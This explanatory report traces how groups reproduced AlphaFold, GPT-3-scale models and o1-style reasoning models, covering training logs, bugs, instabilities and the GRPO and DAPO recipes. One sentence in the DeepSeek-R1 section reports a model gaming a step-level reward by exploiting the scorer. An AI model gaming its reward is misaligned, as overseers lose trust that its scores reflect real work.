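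Training was also unstable. Some runs got stuck at an accuracy of 0.30 to 0.35, while normal runs soon reached about 0.83. In a test of five runs, two converged quickly, two converged late and one never did. The likely cause was a cap on the penalty for large errors. Following DeepMind's procedure, the group applied this cap to every protein in about nine batches out of ten. Early in training most errors are large, and a network learns little from errors above the cap. When the group applied the cap to about 90% of the proteins in each batch, all 15 test runs converged quickly. They still don't know whether the instability came from DeepMind's procedure or from a mistake in their own code.

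Finally, the OpenFold group learned of some errors too late. AlphaFold 2 can use the known structures of similar proteins as templates, but a bug left most of OpenFold's training examples without templates during the first and longest phase of training. OpenFold also limited the size of the adjustments to the model for each batch of proteins as a whole, whereas AlphaFold 2 does so for each protein separately. The Uni-Fold team, which was also rebuilding AlphaFold 2, was the first to notice this difference. A full training run took about 50,000 processor hours, and the OpenFold group did not have the resources to repeat it. Shorter runs were more practical, since the model reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 3% of the training time.

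Despite these problems, OpenFold almost exactly matched AlphaFold 2 on average. Ahdritz and colleagues report that OpenFold had a mean lDDT score of 0.911 on nearly 200 CAMEO structures, and AlphaFold 2 had 0.913. lDDT, which has a maximum of 1, measures how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby atoms. On 90 targets from the next CASP, OpenFold averaged 73.8 out of 100 on another measure and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, which is well within the margin of error. But OpenFold does worse on some tasks that depend heavily on templates, so the averages don't show the effect of the bug.

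The match is also less independent than it looks. *OpenProteinSet*, the companion paper on the training data, says that training everything from scratch would have cost too much, so the group used DeepMind's own trained model to predict the extra structures. About three-quarters of the training examples used these predicted structures. OpenFold therefore learned from AlphaFold 2's outputs as well as from DeepMind's paper and code.

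### AlphaFold 3, published without code

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as DNA and drugs. When DeepMind published it without code, hundreds of scientists signed a petition for more openness, as Science News reported in *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use in November 2024. A group at MIT posted a preprint on its rebuild, Boltz-1, on 20 November, so it must have done most of the work before it could see DeepMind's code.

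The OpenFold Consortium, a nonprofit group of universities and companies, took longer. It aimed to reproduce AlphaFold 3 exactly and to publish everything needed to train the model again. These are the release dates of the two groups' models and how they compare with AlphaFold 3:

| Model | Released | Months after AlphaFold 3 | Accuracy compared with AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltz-1 | November 2024 | 6 | Lower on protein structures |
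| OpenFold3-preview | October 2025 | 17 | About equal for drug-like molecules somewhat similar to the training data, lower for the most unfamiliar ones |
| OpenFold3-preview2 | March 2026 | 22 | Competitive on most kinds of molecule |

The verdict on Boltz-1 comes from *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), which also finds that the model's successor, Boltz-2, predicts structures less well than AlphaFold 3. Boltz-2 can also estimate how strongly a drug binds to a protein. The verdicts on OpenFold3 come from interested parties. *OpenFold3 and The Future of Protein Folding*, which covers the first preview, is by Tamarind Bio, a member of the OpenFold Consortium. The consortium itself announced the results for the second preview, and said that antibodies bound to their targets remain difficult for all current models, including its own. The team's page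 for *OpenFold3-preview* (2025) lists full parity with AlphaFold 3 among the features it is still working on.

Other models of this kind include Chai-1, from the start-up Chai Discovery, and Protenix, from the Chinese company ByteDance. Protenix is described in its paper as a "comprehensive" reproduction of AlphaFold 3. None of the comparisons above shows a rebuild matching AlphaFold 3 in every category, even though DeepMind's code has been available for two years.

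As of November 2026, researchers can still get AlphaFold 3's trained parameters only from Google DeepMind, whose terms limit the model's outputs to non-commercial use, according to *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026). Drug companies therefore have a reason to support a rebuild even if it is slightly less accurate. The March 2026 version of OpenFold3 comes with its training data, code and parameters under licences that allow commercial use.

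### What the rebuilders relied on

None of the groups with a well-documented history worked from a paper alone. RoseTTAFold's makers had no paper to work from, but they had years of experience and their own software. The more accurate of their two versions of the model passed the network's predicted distances and angles to pyRosetta, a version of the modelling software that Baker's laboratory had long used. It did not use end-to-end prediction, one of the main ideas in DeepMind's talk. Other groups had heard the same talk, but none of the other servers on CAMEO did as well that spring.

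Some of the laboratory's expertise had come from DeepMind. Its previous system, trRosetta, was very similar to the first AlphaFold, which DeepMind had explained openly in 2018. After CASP14, the laboratory also knew, like everyone else, that the problem could be solved. AlQuraishi wrote in December 2020 that much of what remained was engineering rather than science. News that a problem could be solved later set off a race among language-model developers too.

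OpenFold relied heavily on released code, parameters and outputs, but it also needed skilled engineers. AlQuraishi had predicted that academics would find DeepMind's software engineering the hardest part to copy, because it would take professional programmers as well as more computers. An early version of OpenFold closely followed DeepMind's code but used a different programming framework, where it often ran out of memory, and the group had to write special code for its processors. Seven of the OpenFold paper's authors worked at the chipmaker NVIDIA.

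The groups that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 could start from OpenFold. In *Behind the scenes*, the foundation that hosts the project reports that OpenFold supplied aligned sequences and predicted structures for training Boltz, Protenix, Chai-1 and OpenFold3. AlphaFold 2 had produced those structures, so the new models probably learned in part from its outputs. The six months Boltz-1 took therefore don't show how long it takes to rebuild such a model from a paper alone.

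There is little sign that personal contact with DeepMind mattered. In an email quoted in *Researchers match DeepMind's AlphaFold2 protein folding power*, Baker credited the ideas in the talk and a lot of brainstorming within his group. AlQuraishi saw the AlphaFold 2 manuscript early as a reviewer, but DeepMind published it long before OpenFold finished training. Contact among the groups that rebuilt AlphaFold is easier to find. Ahdritz and colleagues thank Sergey Ovchinnikov, a co-author of the RoseTTAFold paper, for his support and expertise. But scientists seldom record their conversations in papers. Collins learned of the laser builders' telephone calls only by interviewing them.

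## What training logs show that language-model papers leave out

In November 2021, Meta began training a language model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, and the engineers on call kept a log of the run. Meta published the 114-page log when it released the model the following May. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open models, notes that developers have released complete logbooks only "on rare occasions". These logs show what a team had to work out for itself after reading the original paper.

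### Rebuilding GPT-3

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 was open by later standards. It gave the model's dimensions, the batch size (how much text the model processes before each adjustment) and the learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment). It listed five sources of training text and how heavily OpenAI drew on each, but two were unidentified collections of books. An appendix described a classifier that filtered out low-quality web pages. OpenAI released neither the training code nor the trained parameters. The only mishap the paper reported was a bug that left some test material in the training text, which OpenAI didn't correct because retraining was too expensive. The paper didn't mention whether the training run ever broke down.

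In *OPT* (2022), Zhang, Roller and colleagues set out to roughly match GPT-3. They took most of their settings from OpenAI's paper to reduce the risk of instability, and used parts of Megatron-LM, training software that NVIDIA had made public. Their largest model, OPT-175B, has 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3. They trained it for about two months on 992 GPUs (the processors used for AI).

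Hardware failures forced Zhang and colleagues to restart the run manually at least 35 times and replace over 100 machines. They estimate that failures also caused more than 70 automatic restarts. For each manual restart, they paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, estimates from the total amount of computation that the cluster was training only 52% to 59% of the time. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because the estimate assumes that the GPUs always ran at the highest speed Meta reported.

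The training itself also went wrong. The loss, which measures a model's prediction errors, should fall steadily, but in OPT-175B it sometimes shot up and did not come back down. The team usually fixed this by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint. They had planned to raise the learning rate to 0.00012 over the first 2,000 steps and then lower it in a straight line to a tenth of that, but they changed it by hand several times.

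The engineers also had to choose a checkpoint from before the loss became unstable. They noticed that this instability tended to coincide with very large signals in the network's last layer and a collapse in the scaling factor that keeps tiny numbers from being rounded to zero. So they looked for restart points where the scaling factor was still at least 1 and after which the signals would shrink.

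They tried several other changes during the run. Early on, they lowered the limit on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. They switched to a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled, so they switched back. Resetting the loss-scaling factor sometimes rescued the run, but not always. Moving to a newer version of Megatron-LM made the activations easier to control and sped up training.

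The finished model came close to GPT-3 but did not clearly match it. With no worked examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three, and its results on several others were erratic. With one or more worked examples, its average score was lower than GPT-3's. In *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?*, Yang counts the model as a failure because it did not reach the scores in OpenAI's paper. But part of the gap may come from the tests. On a reading task called MultiRC, Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even with the model OpenAI was selling access to, probably because OpenAI had run the test differently.

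If OPT-175B counts as a match for GPT-3, it came 23 months later, and the final training run took two of those months. We can't tell from the logbook what accounts for the other 21, because Meta may have started late.

BLOOM, a second attempt at an open GPT-3, was released in July 2022 by BigScience, a research collaboration started by the company Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), dozens of contributors worked for a year on the training software and text. BigScience also published its logs, including those of an earlier trial with a model of about 104 billion parameters, which repeatedly became unstable. For BLOOM, the group switched to a number format that copes better with very large and very small values, and added an extra normalisation step at the network's input. The BLOOM paper reports only one loss spike, and the model soon recovered from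 it. Yang counts BLOOM as a failure too, but it was trained on text in 46 human languages, so English tests are a harsh standard for it.

A third open model may have done better. *GLM-130B* (2022), from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu.AI, reports that the model beat the larger GPT-3 on many English benchmarks. The model's developers also struggled with loss spikes, and they published their training logs.

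### Five kinds of missing know-how

The first kind concerns which text to use and in what proportions. Yang suggests in the slides *GPT-3/ChatGPT* that OPT and BLOOM fell short partly because, unlike GPT-3, they had no classifier to remove poor text. OpenAI had described its classifier, so the two teams could have built something similar, but they either decided against it or didn't realise how much it mattered. Other choices about text came from trials. Zhang and colleagues left out parts of the Pile, a public text collection, because those parts seemed to make a small test model less stable. For its SmolLM3 model, Hugging Face first tried a mixture with 25% computer code, the share recommended in a published study, but settled on 10% after scores on English tests fell.

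Developers also need remedies for unstable training. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) recounts that the loss of PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, spiked on about twenty occasions. Google's engineers restarted from an earlier checkpoint and skipped some batches of text, a remedy that a team can copy without understanding why it works. According to Google's paper, the same batches did no harm when the model was trained on them at a different point, so bad text alone was not the cause.

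Settings that suit a small model may not suit a large one. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0006 for their smallest OPT model and about a fifth of that for their largest. This was still twice the rate of 0.00006 listed for GPT-3 in a comparison by Huawei Ascend, Huawei's AI chip business. BLOOM used the same rate as GPT-3, and its run was much more stable. The higher rate may have caused some of OPT's trouble, but the two runs differed in other ways, and repeating one to find out would have been very expensive.

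The fourth kind is the engineering of the computer cluster. A single failed GPU can stop a whole run, and *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open model trained on 480 GPUs, records hardware problems almost every week. The K2 team kept four spare machines ready and saved 360 checkpoints, so each restart lost little work. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3-related interruptions to Llama 3*. Per GPU, this is roughly a quarter of the rate that the OPT team's estimates imply. Meta had also automated much of the work that OPT's engineers did by hand, and software handled all but three of the interruptions with little human help.

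Finally, papers seldom describe the experiments that failed. Hugging Face tried two published methods for choosing the mixture of training text automatically, and neither beat careful trials by hand. It also added extra long documents to SmolLM3's training to help the model handle long inputs, and saw no improvement. Readers who don't know this may spend money repeating the same experiments. Hugging Face used 115,200 GPU-hours on more than 100 test runs for SmolLM3, compared with 276,480 for the main run. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) notes that research and experiments sometimes take ten times as much computation as training the final model.

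### A fault that took a trillion tokens to notice

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) presents its 3-billion-parameter model, SmolLM3, as fully open. The company trained it on 11 trillion tokens (fragments of text) with 384 GPUs in about a month. The company's playbook, published almost four months after the model, describes the faults as well as the final recipe.

Several problems appeared soon after the training run launched. Training slowed sharply because the 24 terabytes of text had overfilled the shared storage system, which began moving files elsewhere in the middle of the run. After the team fixed this, the slowdowns continued, even on a single machine. The program that feeds text to the model was building an index that grew with the planned length of the run, so short test runs had not revealed the problem. The team switched to an older program, and the loss became noisier. This reminded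 them of a bug from a few years before, and they found that this program was reading long documents in order, so one poor file could fill a whole batch. They shuffled the text and started again.

The next fault was much harder to see. SmolLM3 was too big for the memory of one GPU, so the software split its layers between two, a technique called tensor parallelism. Before training began, each GPU filled its share of the parameters with random numbers generated from a seed. The team found the fault in these steps:

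1. After about a trillion tokens, tests on a checkpoint showed SmolLM3 doing worse than its predecessor SmolLM2 had done at the same point, although SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion parameters. Nothing else looked wrong. The loss was falling and the test scores were rising, but too slowly.
2. The team had already tested every change to the architecture and the text in small runs, so it suspected the training software. The most obvious untested difference was tensor parallelism, which SmolLM2 had not needed.
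3. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's set-up, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The version with it had a higher loss throughout and lower test scores.
4. A comparison of the two models' parameters led the team to the seed. Every GPU that shared a layer was using the same one, so the separate parts of the layer started with related values when they should have been independent.
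5. The team changed two lines of code so that each of these GPUs used a different seed. The versions with and without tensor parallelism now matched, and in further tests the 3-billion-parameter models beat SmolLM2, as they should.

The team found and fixed the fault within a day of noticing the poor scores, but it had to throw away the trillion tokens of training. According to the playbook, the restart and debugging used 46,080 GPU-hours, a sixth of the main run. Without the restart, Hugging Face expected to end up with a model about as good as SmolLM2 that had cost almost twice as much to train.

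The earlier 3-billion-parameter tests had not exposed the fault because they all used tensor parallelism, so they had the same handicap and comparisons among them gave sensible results. The team noticed the problem only because it had kept checkpoints of SmolLM2 from the same stage of training. A group training its first model would have had nothing similar to compare with, and might well have blamed the recipe. But anyone who uses the corrected code avoids the fault, even without knowing about it.

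### From the GPT-4 report to the open recipes

In March 2023, OpenAI published a long report on GPT-4 but, citing competition and safety, left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset and the training method. OpenAI explained that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models, but not how to build those models or GPT-4 itself. Two months later, Google withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2, although it had described the first PaLM in detail, including its loss spikes. Since then, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have mostly published test results and safety evaluations for their leading models and said little about how they trained them.

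Other developers have published much more. These are the main differences between the releases:

| Model or project | Architecture and settings | Training text | Training code | Problems and failed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Published | Sources listed, two unidentified | Withheld | One bug |
| OPT-175B (2022) | Published | Sources listed | Released | 114-page logbook |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
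| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Published | Described in outline | Some components released | Very little |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | Published | Released | Released | Playbook |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Published | Released | Released | Training logs and test runs |
| Marin (since 2025) | Published | Released | Released | Running public list |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, explained the architecture of DeepSeek-V3 and the engineering of its cluster in unusual detail. The company says in its report that the training run recovered from any loss spikes and never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint. But another group could not rebuild the model from the report, because DeepSeek says little about where its 14.8 trillion tokens of text came from or how it filtered them.

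The DeepSeek-V3 report also leaves out most of the work that led to the recipe. DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.6 million, but said that this excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation changes one component to see what it contributes.) *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out this exclusion and cites analysts who estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. That hardware also served other projects, so the gap between the two figures is not the cost of the missing know-how. But a rival that budgeted $5.6 million to match DeepSeek-V3 would be assuming that it could get every choice right the first time.

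The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 with its training text, code and intermediate checkpoints. Epoch AI reports that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. But its recipe included distillation, so some of its ability came from other models, and readers can't learn from the recipe how the developers of those models produced that ability.

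Marin, a project to develop models entirely in public, goes furthest in recording experiments. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* links each experiment to a discussion page and, in many cases, to the data from the run and a conclusion. For example, when the model's output scores grew out of control late in training, the team found that a penalty called z-loss limited their growth. The hand-curated list includes only experiments with at least one run or report, so it can't show which ideas the team rejected without trying them, or why.

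These open projects are also much smaller than the leading closed ones. SmolLM3 used 384 GPUs, and the largest Olmo 3 and early Marin models have 32 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as GPT-3. Their logs contain little about faults that appear only on tens of thousands of GPUs. The recipes for teaching models to reason step by step, which people trying to reproduce GPT-3 did not need, have a separate publication history.

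### How much of it is tacit

Most of this know-how is unpublished detail. A list of text sources, a learning rate, a procedure for replacing broken machines and the result of a failed experiment all fit on a page, and at least one team has written down each of them. OpenAI presumably had similar records for GPT-4 and chose not to publish them.

Only some of the know-how for keeping training stable can be written down. The OPT team's rule for choosing a restart point probably began as a hunch about which graphs looked healthy, but the published version is precise enough to program. Other remedies still depend on experience. Hugging Face recognised its shuffling problem because people on the team remembered an old bug. They can now describe that bug, but they can't write instructions for faults that nobody has met yet. They say that something new still surprises them in every run, even after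 many models.

Deciding which experiments to run is the hardest part to put into writing. Hugging Face advises readers to test only changes that would help their particular use or improve the training, but guessing which ones will takes judgement. Its playbook describes training as "a learning-by-doing discipline", and Hugging Face claims that teams improve faster if they train a model every quarter instead of every year. Even this candid account is tidier than what happened. Hugging Face first describes choosing its tests for the later stages of training as an orderly process, then admits that it was short of time and began training before many of the tests were ready.

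The amount of computation used for experiments gives a rough idea of how far published recipes can replace this judgement. Epoch AI finds that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computation for experiments than for final training runs, although they can read every open recipe. Some of those experiments must be attempts at something new, so the figure doesn't measure how much computation goes into rediscovering what others already know. But it suggests that reading the recipes has not let these companies go straight to the final run.

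Experience may also matter less than it did. Hugging Face thinks that two or three people with enough computing power could probably pretrain a model like Llama 3 today. It also advises teams to start from an existing model's design and settings, which already contain much of what other groups learned by trial and error. But people still teach its lessons in person. In August 2026, Argonne National Laboratory, which runs some of the largest American supercomputers, gave a lecture for specialists in large-scale computing who might never have trained a language model. The laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) describes the contents as "lessons-learned" and "do-this-not-that from real runs".

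## Reasoning models, from secret method to public recipe

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it can identify a mistake partway through and try another approach. OpenAI announced the first one, o1, on 12 September 2024 and kept the training method secret. Six months later, anyone could download code and data for training such a model. The method became public in stages, so it is possible to compare what other groups achieved with different amounts of information.

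### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that o1's accuracy rose with more training and with more time to think. It does not name the algorithm, describe the training problems or explain how OpenAI scored the model's answers.

On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the first attempt, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12%.

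OpenAI hid o1's reasoning (its "chain of thought") and showed users a summary instead. Its reasons included "competitive advantage", user experience, and the option of monitoring the unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation. But it published eight examples of the reasoning, and three of o1's developers discussed the model in general terms in a talk that October. Rivals therefore knew what kind of training had worked and what the model's reasoning looked like.

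### The first attempts to copy o1

In *O1 Replication Journey*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) described their first four weeks of work, up to 8 October. They were mostly academics in Shanghai, and matching o1 was not their goal. To guess how o1 worked, they studied OpenAI's eight examples of its reasoning. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" seemed to mark where the model changed course, and two doctoral students in mathematics traced the structure of its arguments. To the group, the reasoning looked like a search through a tree of possible steps, in which the model backs out of dead ends.

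Qin and colleagues built trees of reasoning steps. One model proposed steps, another judged whether each step was correct, and the group turned paths through the tree, including the wrong turns, into training examples. After training on 327 of these examples, a small model scored about 8 percentage points higher on a mathematics test than after conventional training. The group called this method the most crucial part of o1 they had decoded, but admitted that they had too little evidence to confirm their account of how o1 reasons.

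Six weeks later, the same research group described a shortcut. In the second part of *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) prompted one of OpenAI's o1 models to write long solutions to mathematics problems. They then trained an open-weight model on tens of thousands of these solutions, which is distillation in the looser sense. Their model solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, one more than o1-preview, the early version of o1 released in September. The result is less surprising because, as *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out, the solutions came from o1-mini, which does better than o1-preview on the AIME and solved 21 of the 30 problems.

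Huang and colleagues wrote that other groups were doing the same, and called the practice "widespread but often undisclosed". Outsiders could hardly check this, because the companies then announcing rivals to o1 revealed so little. Huang and colleagues rated several of these models for openness on a scale of 100. DeepSeek-R1-Lite got 20, k0Math from Moonshot AI got 16, and Skywork O1 from Kunlun got 0. The points were all for explaining how the companies had tested their models, not how they had trained them. Huang and colleagues gave their own paper 79, but they too withheld some details of the distillation, citing OpenAI's terms of use. They had a good problem-solver within ten weeks of o1's announcement, but still didn't know how OpenAI had trained it.

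Alibaba's QwQ and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking also appeared before the end of 2024. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI's announcement, Moonshot AI described its model Kimi k1.5 and DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek let anyone download R1's trained parameters and explained its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares R1 with the December 2024 version of o1:

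| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| AIME 2025 (set after R1's training) | 80% | 75% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2061 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (recall of facts) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's scores on the main tests from OpenAI's reports. DeepSeek took about four months to match o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, but R1 remained clearly behind in factual knowledge.

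### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the version of its V3 model that had been through pretraining only. It gave R1-Zero no worked examples of reasoning. Training repeated these steps 10,400 times:

1. For each of 32 questions, the model wrote 16 answers. An instruction told it to reason first and then give its final answer.
2. A program gave each answer a reward. A mathematics answer earned a point if the final result was correct, and a computer program had to pass a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places.
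3. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) adjusted the model so that the better answers in each group became more likely.

GRPO is a variant of PPO. It adjusts the model to maximise this quantity:

J(θ) = average over q of (1/G) · Σᵢ { min[ rᵢ(θ) · Aᵢ , clip(rᵢ(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ] − β · Dᵢ(θ) }

- θ stands for the model's parameters and q for a question. G is the number of answers to each question, here 16, and i numbers them. Σᵢ adds up the results for all G answers.
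- rᵢ(θ) is the ratio from PPO, here the adjusted model's probability for answer i divided by the old model's.
- Aᵢ, the advantage, equals (Rᵢ − m) / s. Rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.
- min, clip and ε work as in PPO.
- Dᵢ(θ) measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, an earlier copy of itself. It equals x − log x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for answer i divided by the adjusted model's. It is zero if the two agree.
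- β sets the weight of this penalty. DeepSeek used 0.001.

If four of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. PPO would need a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the rewards. GRPO instead compares each answer with the rest of its group, which saves memory and computation.

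R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, although nobody had shown it examples of self-correction. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages:

1. People and another model rewrote some of R1-Zero's correct answers in a clear, conversational style. DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand of these, after which it scored 59.0% on AIME 2024.
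2. Reinforcement learning followed, as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for staying in one language. The score rose to 74.0%.
3. The resulting model answered many more questions. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct answers, added about 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and trained on the whole set. The score reached 78.1%.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning added rewards from models that judge whether a reply is helpful and harmless. The final score was 79.8%.

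Even a careful reader can get such a pipeline wrong. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover R1, describes the third stage as continuing from the second-stage model, but according to DeepSeek's list of settings, it starts again from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

Guo and colleagues also reported that two ideas had failed, both of which were part of Qin and colleagues' guess about o1. One was to reward each step of the reasoning, but steps were hard to define and check, and the model learned to exploit the system that scored them. The other was tree search, which did not scale up because a text can continue in far more ways than a game of chess. OpenAI has not said whether it used either idea. But R1-Zero showed that a model can learn to backtrack without them, so the eight examples had led outsiders to techniques they didn't need. The people who rebuilt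 AlphaFold had made a similar mistake about its "SE(3)-equivariant" component.

### What the R1 paper left out

DeepSeek had also tried reinforcement learning on a smaller public model, Qwen2.5-32B, and reported a score of 47% on AIME 2024. Other groups could start from the same model and try to match that score. In March 2025, about two months after R1's release, *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) described an attempt by ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Their first run, with plain GRPO, scored only 30%.

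They then made five changes, one after another. These are the scores after each change, averaged over 32 attempts at the test:

| Version | AIME 2024 | Why the change helps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | |
| + Overlong filtering: ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% | The model no longer loses reward for sound reasoning that ran out of space |
| + Clip-higher: raise the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 | 38% | Unlikely words can gain probability faster, so the model keeps trying different approaches |
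| + Soft overlong punishment: penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | 41% | The model learns to avoid excessive length without a sudden penalty |
| + Token-level loss: give every token equal weight | 42% | Long answers count in proportion to their length, so the model learns more from good ones and is less inclined to ramble |
| + Dynamic sampling: drop questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50% | Every question left in the batch teaches the model something |
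| DeepSeek's run | 47% | |

The reason for the last change is in the GRPO formula. If all 16 answers to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. As the model improves, it gets all 16 answers right on more questions, so a growing share of each batch contributes nothing to training.

Clip-higher fixes a loss of variety in the model's answers. With ε at 0.2, raising a word's probability from 1% improves the training objective only up to 1.2% in a round of training, while a word at 90% can go all the way to 100%. Common choices therefore crowd out rare ones, and the answers soon become nearly identical.

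The final version beat DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps. Yu and colleagues also dropped the penalty for moving away from the reference model, because a model must change a lot to learn long reasoning. They released their training code and about 17,000 mathematics problems.

The gain from each change depends partly on the order in which the changes were added. The test has only 30 problems, so a rise from 41% to 42% is about a third of a problem and could easily be chance. The 8-point rise from dynamic sampling is more convincing.

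Yu and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left out critical details, since others had also struggled to reproduce its results. They cited seven works as evidence, but two date from 2024, before R1 existed. Their own choices may also explain part of the gap between 30% and 47%. They trained only on mathematics, while DeepSeek also used coding and science problems, and they limited answers to 20,480 tokens where DeepSeek allowed 32,768.

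Some of what they learned is hard to reduce to a list of fixes. They write that changes they had good reason to think would help often did not, and that small differences in data or settings could grow into large ones. So they kept watching the length and variety of the model's answers for signs of trouble.

### What came out later

By January 2026, DeepSeek had published a much longer version of its paper, with many of the missing settings, including the value of ε. DeepSeek had set ε to 10 in the first round of reinforcement learning for R1, compared with the usual 0.2 in PPO. A token could become up to 11 times as likely before the upper limit applied. There was effectively no lower limit, because 1 − 10 is negative and a ratio of probabilities can't be. Guo and colleagues say that this setting "plays a crucial role", because a low value stops the model from learning from many of its tokens.

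Yu and colleagues had also raised the upper limit, but only to 1.28. DeepSeek doesn't list ε for its run on Qwen2.5-32B, so this setting may not account for the gap between the two groups. Still, it is a clear case of unpublished detail, because DeepSeek considered this single number crucial and the original paper's readers had to find a substitute by experiment.

DeepSeek also compared GRPO with PPO on a mathematics test. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how far it relies on its second network's predictions. PPO did much worse than GRPO with λ at its default of 0.95, but came close with λ at 1. A group that tried PPO with the default setting could have concluded that R1's success depended on GRPO, even though changing λ would have worked almost as well.

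The longer version also describes the training problems, which included 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 in science, 15,000 in logic, 17,000 programming-contest questions and 8,000 bugs to fix. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check. DeepSeek promises in the paper to release the training data, but gives only "xxx" as the web address. DeepSeek has released code for running R1, while outsiders who want working training code can use DAPO's.

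DeepSeek also disclosed that some web pages in the base model's training text contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and says it did not include these answers deliberately. The training text ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, so those pages are unlikely to have contained o1's reasoning.

Researchers now treat the fixes in DAPO as standard parts and choose among them. *UloRL* (2025), on training models to write very long answers, adopts dynamic sampling and the equal weighting of tokens, and drops the reference-model penalty. Its code builds on verl, the public training software that DAPO used. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) briefly justifies each of DAPO's main techniques and then develops dynamic sampling further. By September 2026, researchers were also applying the recipe to video. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026) uses it to train a model to understand very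 short dramas, but leaves out dynamic sampling, which had brought the largest gain in mathematics.

### Why others caught up so quickly

Other companies did not need more compute than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that training R1, including its base model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for o1 is ten times as high, 4 × 10²⁵, but it calls this a "speculative guesstimate". Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added relatively little compute.

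The reasoning stage was a small part of R1's cost. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero and R1 together took 147,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $294,000 at $2 an hour, about a twentieth of the training cost it gave for V3. The two reinforcement-learning runs took less than two weeks combined on 512 GPUs. Most of the four months must therefore have gone on something else, such as experiments or waiting for a good enough base model. DeepSeek did not release V3, the base model for R1, until December 2024.

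Some of the work may have come before OpenAI's announcement. Guo and colleagues describe a test of reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model from August 2024, "prior to the launch" of o1. This may mean only that the model, not the test, came before o1. If DeepSeek ran the test before September 2024, it already had the core of the method when OpenAI announced o1, and the work took longer than four months.

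Earlier research gave everyone a start. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1. Other researchers had shown by 2022 that models do better when they write out intermediate steps, and that they can improve by training on their own correct reasoning. The goal of combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was no secret either. The investment firm Sequoia Capital calls it "a holy grail for many leading AI labs" in its introduction to a podcast, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

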